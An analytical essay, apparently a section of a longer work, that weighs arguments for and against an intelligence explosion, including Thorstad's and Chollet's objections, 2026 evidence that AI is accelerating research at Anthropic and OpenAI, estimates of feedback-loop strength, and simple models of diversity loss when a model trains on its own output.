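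Research productivity has fallen in several fields. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry devoted vastly more labour and capital to it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites the same study for the estimate that productivity across all research may be halving about every 13 years.

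AI systems that do research would avoid one cause of this decline. Human scientists need more and more time to learn what others have already discovered, whereas a machine can store it all. Thorstad replies that easy discoveries would still be scarce, whoever does the research. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli's examples include removing duplicated text and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

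Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can accept all of this, because the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of the research. A reader makes this point in a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper. The chip figures illustrate it. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled 21 to 22 times from 1971 to 2014. The effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took on average about 14 percent more effort than the one before.

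If AI systems did all the chip research and ran on the chips they designed, every doubling of capacity would also double the research labour. Each doubling would require only 14 percent more labour than the last but would have twice as much available, so it would take 57 percent as long. An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion by a wide margin.

The same calculation weakens Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. If chip capacity is used as the measure of intelligence, recalcitrance still falls after accounting for the historical rise in effort, only a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed.

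The example favours the defenders, since it treats labour as the only input and assumes that twice the labour achieves twice as much. Ord notes that Moore's law has also needed increasing amounts of capital, and faster thinking does not by itself provide researchers with new factories. Even so, the example shows that the critics have to establish that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI can add to the research effort, not just that ideas are getting harder to find.

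*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to technology in general. Its model includes falling research productivity, but a decade would still bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the normal pace, given what the paper calls a conservative estimate of the growth in research effort. This result depends on whether AI could supply that much effort. For AI research itself, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cautions that the returns to effort are hard to estimate well.

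### The burden of proof, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This raises the standard of proof for amplification without contradicting any of Chalmers's premises. Rapid growth is common, but it rarely keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, so a few suggestive considerations should leave people doubtful.

The reader who commented on the digest questioned whether the claim is so extraordinary. Some analyses suggest that the world economy's growth has accelerated over the long run, and a claim that an old pattern will continue needs less proof than a claim that it will break. But the reader conceded that faster economic growth would not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence. AI researchers' opinions do not settle the matter either. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*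 reports, they gave a median probability of 20 percent to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Thorstad's standard seems right for the claim that machines will exceed people as people exceed mice, but it is harder to apply to the more modest claim that AI could cause several years of unusually fast progress.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks counts against both the proportionality thesis and the words "soon after". If one component of an algorithm cannot run faster, it limits the speed of the whole algorithm, just as a few tasks that only people can do would limit automated research. Software may have little room for improvement in areas where computer scientists have worked for decades. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build however good the design is. A more intelligent designer might therefore fail to produce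 a proportionately better successor, or might take a long time to produce one.

Progress can still accelerate greatly despite a bottleneck. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot run new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still mean fifty years' work in one year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests ways to loosen such constraints, including reanalysing old data, running more experiments in parallel and eventually having robots carry them out.

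Physical limits could also restrict how far amplification goes. By the time Thorstad wrote, the best chips had transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits risked overheating if engineers packed in more transistors. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would end any explosion, but he thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the highest intelligence they allow. Limits on today's chips make growth slower and more expensive, but they do not show where that maximum is.

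### Better hardware and measured performance

Thorstad's remaining reason concerns the step from computing power to intelligence. It counts most directly against Bostrom's use of Moore's law, and less directly against the proportionality thesis, which relates intelligence to design ability and does not involve hardware.

The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence followed the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow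 faster than exponentially.

Whether progress in chess and Go is exponential depends on the scale, since steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially. The odds of winning at chess are a candidate, but it is hard to say why they should be a better measure of intelligence than Elo points.

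Chess ratings also have a ceiling, which no change of scale can remove. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts perfect play at about 3,600 points. AlphaZero, a program that may have reached 3,500, would score about 36 percent against a perfect opponent. The best programs gain about 50 points a year, so their ratings would soon level off, whether the earlier growth was called linear or exponential. Because the game itself sets this limit, the levelling-off would not show that the methods behind the programs had no room left to improve.

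An intelligence explosion depends on how much sooner each improvement arrives. If doubling computing power halves the time needed to design a better system, the process accelerates even if test scores rise by only a few points. Large gains in test scores don't accelerate it if the design time stays the same. Thorstad's comparisons are a strong reason not to treat transistor counts as a measure of intelligence, but they provide little direct evidence about the speed of AI research.

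### Intelligence and its environment

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, objected to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without limit whatever its situation. He argued that a mind develops together with its body, its culture and the problems it faces. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities. Improving the brain alone would therefore be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. This challenges the proportionality thesis, because a better-designed mind in an unchanged environment would not be proportionately more capable.

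Chollet also argued that no individual human could design an AI greater than themselves. In his view, civilisation does that, through books, computers and the work of countless people, and a single AI would depend on civilisation just as much. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve most of the world's major problems or take over the world.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answered that humans are too alike for the differences between them to show what a very different mind could do. He considered the gap between humans and chimpanzees more informative, and said it is enormous in practice even though both depend on their surroundings. He agreed that a mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, but said it does not follow that it needs a great deal, or that collecting it takes decades instead of days. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed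 human players in three days without studying human games, though the rules of Go still determined who had won.

Yudkowsky made the point about experience more precise with an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). This gives one half before any tosses and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The same rule works for a coin with any other bias, usually within a few hundred tosses. He used this against Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than chance across all possible problems. He argued that the real world has regularities, so a method that can find many kinds of regularity is general in every way that matters in practice.

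The coin example also shows what Chollet gets right. The rule's estimate moves from one half to two thirds only because someone tossed the coin, and a faster computer or a more elegant program would not change it without tosses. Yudkowsky's argument is good evidence that an intelligent system can learn a lot from a little data, but the system still has to get that data from outside itself.

Benthall reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2017, through an analysis of prediction. He considered a system that starts with some beliefs and revises them as evidence arrives, and listed four ways in which its predictions could improve:

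- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It could obtain better data, for which there is no fixed limit, but only by interacting with whatever it is trying to predict.

A system can redesign itself to be more accurate and faster, but only up to a limit. Further progress depends on data, and Benthall argued that nobody can say how hard data are to collect without a model of the system's environment. If new data became steadily harder to find, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) would rise and there might be no explosion. He did not show that data become harder to find, or that existing systems are near the limits of accuracy and speed. If accuracy or speed could still improve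 a lot, self-redesign could make a system much more capable before it needed more data.

Chollet and Benthall anticipated the claim that a self-improving AI would run short of outside information, though neither based the argument on a system learning from its own output. They argued that better design cannot replace contact with the world, which leaves open how much contact a system would have. Chalmers had already replied to earlier critics that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, people can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. That reply also applies here, but the proportionality thesis would then have to hold for the whole arrangement, including whatever it takes to gather information, not just the program.

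### Slower progress without lost ability

Of the objections, Chollet's earlier *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) comes closest to predicting an end to progress. Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each chose the discoveries with the greatest total impact that their limited effort allowed. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet described the decline as exponential, though these three figures do not fall by a constant proportion.

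Chollet modelled a self-improving AI whose discoveries speed up its later work but shrink in impact by a fixed factor each time. The impacts add up to a finite total, so the speed-up is limited too. Eventually, each discovery takes about as long as the one before but has less impact, and the rate of progress falls towards zero. Chollet allowed that progress could look exponential at first if enough large discoveries were available. His result follows from assuming that the pool of discoveries is finite and that the best ones are made first, but he had no data to support this assumption.

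Even this AI never becomes less capable, because it keeps every discovery it has made and goes on adding smaller ones. Intelligence also still grows every year if recalcitrance rises as in Benthall's model, and a bottleneck delays the next system without damaging the present one. If these critics are right, an intelligence explosion might never start, or might fade into slow progress, but they have given no reason to expect AI to lose abilities it already has.

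Benthall noted that learning from a biased sample can make a system's predictions worse, even if it revises its beliefs correctly. He meant data about the world, but a system's own output can also be a biased sample.

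## How strong the feedback was by late 2026

Much of the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from chips, medicines and crops. In 2026, two leading AI companies opened some of their research records, which provided more direct evidence about AI research. The records suggest that AI was already speeding up its own development, but they do not settle whether the process could sustain itself.

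### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time-horizon measure, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

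The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. From October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio also depends on the index's scale, because a point on the index, like a point in a chess rating, has no natural size.

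When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released, which raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. A jump alone does not fit the unreleased models, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well.

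METR guessed that AI caused most, perhaps 80 percent, of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short comments begun in 2024, proposed a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI coding assistants, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same advance later. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the original index, also found acceleration in three of four capability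 measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

This objection explains the timing well, and it is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. METR mainly credits AI with keeping progress fast a year later. But OpenAI's models also kept improving at their faster pace after 2024 without much help from AI, so a lasting acceleration is not enough to show that AI was the cause. METR had other reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.

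Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

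They have some reason to do so, since METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

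### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other new evidence comes from pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the average loss, a measure of prediction error, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of these data, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the earlier period and about 17 percent a year in the later one.

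A sevenfold change is much larger than anything in the Anthropic data, but it is weaker evidence of AI improving itself. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. After the fix, OpenAI could have made further quick gains by using computing power it previously couldn't use. If so, the steep stretch would reflect ordinary human research that arrived late, and the rate would drop again once OpenAI had caught up.

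gw does not claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it. It is a reasonable default, because the steep part of the data covers less than a year and a one-off recovery would look much the same as feedback over so short a period. More models from OpenAI would help to tell them apart, since a recovery would run out and feedback would not.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect anything models learn later, in reinforcement learning. Broader capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that could explain this difference. Models may vary in how well they use additional output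 tokens, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from working at length on a problem.

### Why faster progress is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A company can double its rate of progress with AI's help and still be far from an intelligence explosion. The extra speed might require ever more staff and computing power, or it might come from tools that help once and then stop adding anything. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate with computing power held fixed, and divides it into three links:

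- from capability to research labour: how much more research work better AI can do;
- from research labour to total research effort: how much the extra work achieves when the computing power for experiments stays the same;
- from total research effort to capability: how much AI improves as a result, given that ideas get harder to find.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three. Suppose a 10 percent gain in capability provides 20 percent more research labour, which increases total effort by 10 percent, which raises capability by another 5 percent. That is half the original gain, so the loop's strength is 0.5. Each later round adds half as much as the one before, and the gains die out unless something else adds to them. At a strength of 1, each round adds as much as the last, and above 1, each adds more. This is the same dividing line as r = 1 in the growth equation.

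METR's figures measure the speed of the whole process, not the strength of any one link, so Davidson's conclusions about each link are tentative.

**From capability to research labour.** Davidson revised his view of this link the most. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, coding assistants alone have more than doubled researchers'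 output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, worked backwards from the doubled rate of progress to the labour it would require. The calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms. If each contributed half and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
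2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps growing. After several months, it might be about 10 times the original amount.

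Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it is not evidence that AI did. The staff's estimate is independent of that calculation, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

**From research labour to total effort.** Davidson made only a minor revision here, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what extra labour achieves. Anthropic sped up even though its training computation did not grow any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. He finds a more moderate view plausible, in which computing power limits research to several times its present speed.

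Present data can hardly distinguish this moderate view from one with no limit. In Cotra's model, labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and ten times the labour makes the search for better algorithms about 3.2 times as fast. Now suppose instead that 24 percent of research time originally went on experiments that no amount of labour can shorten. Ten times the labour again makes research about 3.2 times as fast, but more labour has very different effects:

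| Research labour | Speed if labour can partly replace experiments | Speed if some experiments cannot be shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.2 times |

If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson argued in 2025, the 24 percent in the example would shrink. But Davidson now adds that some algorithms may show their advantage only in very large training runs, in which case small experiments would not find them.

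METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the following twelve months (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This is some evidence against an early limit, but METR was not confident about it, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. Progress at twice the old speed today would also be consistent with a limit at four times the old speed.

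**From total effort to capability.** Davidson became slightly more optimistic about this link because some of the acceleration in late 2025 apparently came without extra effort. He points out that the less someone credits AI with the faster progress, the more they should conclude that research effort has become more productive, unless other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew faster.

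### Estimates of r

The links are strong enough together exactly when r is above 1. The most direct way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, each doubling of effort brought two doublings of efficiency. If AI then did the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the effort and bring two more doublings of efficiency.

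In March 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. Software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1 once AI does all the research.

The method measures research effort by the number of human researchers, but over the same years researchers also gained much more computing power for experiments. If that computing power produced part of the improvement, the method overstates the researchers' contribution, and r could be below 1 when computing power is fixed. The dispute about computing power is therefore largely a dispute about r as well.

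Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better AI continuing to speed up researchers, who keep producing better AI. On that assumption, the simplest projection of the 2026 figures leads to superintelligence within a year. The figures show that AI research sped up, and probably that AI was a large part of the reason, but a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 could have produced the same speed-up. Davidson considers METR's findings definite evidence of accelerating progress but concludes that it "could still go either way".

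### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion shortly before METR's assessment appeared. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. The argument has these steps:

1. AI already exceeds people at some narrow tasks, but real research is harder than the tasks in benchmarks.
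2. Impressive gains in what AI produces therefore turn into much smaller gains in progress.
3. Progress gets harder over time, so keeping up even a steady pace takes exponentially more resources.
4. Better AI adds to those resources, but part or all of its contribution may go on maintaining the existing pace.
5. The loop sustains itself only if the improvement in AI supplies all the extra effort that the next improvement needs. On the best data available in September 2026, it supplied between a tenth and a fifth.

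Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep AI improving at a steady pace. With feedback of Naam's strength, a year of improvement in AI would by itself raise research effort by only about 7 to 15 percent. People would have to provide the rest by hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

In the terms used above, Naam's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At a strength of 0.2, each gain of 1 that people bring about leads to further gains of 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, for a total of 1.25. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. Naam's estimate therefore implies that AI would speed up its own development by 11 to 25 percent. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

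METR's figures allow a rough test. If AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress 1.72 times as fast. A loop that had settled at that speed would have a strength of 1 − 1/1.72, or about 0.42. The same calculation for METR's other figures gives a wide range:

| METR's estimate | Speed-up due to AI, at 80 percent | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 1.08 | 0.07 |
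| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| 2.9 (highest of the alternative analyses) | 2.52 | 0.60 |

By METR's main estimate, the loop is two to four times as strong as Naam calculated but less than half as strong as it would need to be. If β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.4 as in the earlier example, Naam's range gives an r of about 0.64 to 0.68, and METR's main estimate gives about 0.77.

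The test is better at showing that Naam's figure was probably too low than at showing that the true figure is below 1. The formula can never return a strength of 1 or more, because it assumes that the effects of each gain have finished working through the loop. Anthropic's acceleration was only a year old, so some effects may still have been to come, in which case the loop was stronger than the table suggests. The loop was weaker than the table suggests if much of the speed-up came from researchers adopting AI tools for the first time, which they can do only once.

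Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings are hard to reconcile with no acceleration at all, but they do not show a runaway process. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data were needed. Cotra's calculation supports part of Naam's argument, since getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour is a sharply diminishing return. Naam seems, however, to have underestimated how quickly AI could supply the labour.

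### Agents on open-ended research

The feedback loop could also weaken if AI is good at only some parts of research. Tadepalli's model requires AI to take on more kinds of research tasks as well as become more efficient. Most tests of AI research cover tasks that a program can score.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the other kind. Salvaggio cited this experiment in support of the microphone comparison. In its "shadow evaluation", agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. The papers' human authors then graded the results.

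One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

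The research was poor. The human authors rated the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

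Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later named. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, although they needed new data or a new method. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case its judgements could help train better researchers. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

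Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model does not explain the result. Developers have since released stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result is best read as a description of mid-2026 agents. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests on these newer models. METR later also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

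It is less clear how much this weakness slows the loop. Patel argues that AI companies mainly need to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models more capable, and that persistent trial and error on well-defined problems can find such methods without deep new theory. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If Patel is right, AI could greatly speed up its own development while remaining a poor independent scientist. That would fit both the doubled progress at Anthropic and the two rejected papers.

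### Improvement on partly self-made material

None of these measurements shows a decline in learning, although the models already learn from a good deal of AI-generated material, including their own attempts in reinforcement learning and other synthetic data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model. Over the same period, Anthropic's capability index rose faster than before, and pre-training loss fell at both companies.

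OpenAI's loss data are the more useful evidence against degradation. If training on AI-written material had made the models assign lower probabilities to rare patterns in code, their loss on the test sample would have tended to rise. It fell instead, and OpenAI used the same sample for every model, so easier test material cannot explain the fall. But the loss is an average, so it could have fallen even if the models got worse at rare patterns, as long as they improved enough on common ones. The sample also contains only code, so it could not show whether a model had lost knowledge of a rare disease.

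The capability index has a similar limitation. It measures whether models solve well-specified tasks, but not whether their answers have become less varied or whether they have lost knowledge that the tasks do not require. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR noted that models were nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. As that happens, the index becomes less able to detect further gains or small losses.

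These systems also had plenty of outside signal. Test suites and answer keys checked many of the models' attempts, experiments showed whether a new training method worked, and people chose most of the research directions. The record is therefore evidence against the broad claim that AI gets worse whenever it learns from AI-written material. It provides little evidence about premise 3 of the decline argument, which concerns learning without an outside signal, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running a closed loop.

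## What happens in theory when a model learns only from itself

Simple mathematical models of self-training can test premise 3 even without records from a real closed loop. They show which conditions cause a stall, which cause degradation, and how much outside information prevents them. Zenil and colleagues analyze several such models in a paper whose main conclusion changed during 2026.

### Perfect copying

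Let Q be the current model and R its successor. Suppose R learns from an unlimited supply of Q's output, with the usual logarithmic penalty for bad predictions. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

average penalty = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable Q's output is and does not depend on R. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest when R is an exact copy of Q.

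For example, suppose Q answers a certain question correctly 70 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 30 percent. A successor with the same habits has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A worse successor, correct 60 percent of the time, has a penalty of 0.91 bits. But a better one, correct 80 percent of the time, also has a higher penalty, 0.92 bits. Training would push the better successor back down to 70 percent, because it is scored only against Q's output.

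Perfect self-imitation is therefore a stall. More computing power would not help, since it would only bring the successor closer to an exact copy.

This result depends on an unlimited supply of output and a successor that can represent everything its predecessor does. If the supply is limited, the successor can get worse instead of just stalling.

### Copying from a limited sample

Suppose, as a simple example, that the first model is a fair coin. Someone tosses it 100 times, gets 54 heads, and builds a second coin that comes up heads 54 percent of the time. They toss the second coin 100 times to build a third, and so on. Each coin is the best fit to the tosses of the one before.

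Zenil and colleagues measure diversity, V, by the probability that two independent outputs of a model differ. If the model gives its possible outputs the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

V = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

For a fair coin, V is 1 − (¼ + ¼) = ½. If each model learns from N outputs of its predecessor, then on average

V of the successor = (1 − 1/N) × V of the predecessor

The factor arises because producing an output from the new coin amounts to picking one of the N recorded tosses at random. Two outputs come from the same recorded toss with probability 1/N, and then they must match. Otherwise they come from two separate tosses of the old coin, which differ with probability V. With N = 2, for instance, the two recorded tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which leaves a coin with no diversity, and differ half the time, which leaves a fair coin. The average diversity is ¼, half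 the original ½.

With N = 100, expected diversity shrinks by 1 percent each generation and halves in about 69 generations, because 0.99 to the power 69 is about one half. It halves in about 7 generations with N = 10 and in about 6,900 with N = 10,000.

These are averages over many possible runs. In any single run, the coin's bias wanders up and down until, in some generation, every toss comes out the same way. From then on, the coin can produce only that result. Population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how a gene variant takes over or disappears from a small population by chance.

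When a model learns only from its own output, its accuracy drifts at random, with no overall tendency to rise or fall. If it starts out answering a question correctly 70 percent of the time, there is a 70 percent chance that its line of successors ends up always right and a 30 percent chance that it ends up always wrong. Some models improve, but only by chance, and average accuracy over many runs stays at 70 percent throughout.

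Rare knowledge, like the rare disease in the earlier example, disappears much sooner than the formula might suggest. With a sample of 100, something that makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs has about a 90 percent chance of being lost in the first generation, while expected diversity falls by just 1 percent. An overall measure of diversity can therefore remain high long after most rare cases have disappeared.

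A larger sample slows the loss, and a sample that grows fast enough almost prevents it. If the sample size N starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected loss of diversity over all generations is about 2 percent. If N grows by only 100 examples per generation, expected diversity still falls to zero eventually. So even a completely closed loop could avoid most of the damage, but it would have to keep producing more training material just to preserve the diversity it already had.

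Several models that learn from each other still form a closed loop. Suppose ten coins pool their outputs, and each successor learns from 100 tosses drawn from the pool. Together they behave like one coin whose successor learns from 1,000 tosses, so the pool's expected diversity halves in about 690 generations instead of 69. The early version of Zenil's paper also concluded, in general terms, that a group of models loses diversity more slowly than one model but gains no new information about the world.

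*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a much faster rate of damage for models that fit a bell curve to their predecessor's output, with a lower bound that grows with the square of the number of generations. The bound cannot hold as stated. With 100 million examples per generation, it implies that the curve would have almost nothing in common with the original after a million generations. But the average of such a sample typically misses the true average by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, and a million random errors of that size add up to about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two curves would still overlap by more than 90 percent.

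### A fixed share of outside data

Now let a share α of each round's training material come from an outside source that does not change, and the rest from the current model. If samples are unlimited and every fit is perfect, the successor is a weighted average:

new model = α × outside source + (1 − α) × old model

The model's error, the gap between its probabilities and those of the outside source, is multiplied by 1 − α in each round. Suppose the outside source is a fair coin and the model starts at 70 percent heads. With α at 10 percent, the model moves to 68 percent, then 66.2, then 64.6, and gradually approaches 50. It approaches 50 with any constant share above zero, but a smaller share takes longer.

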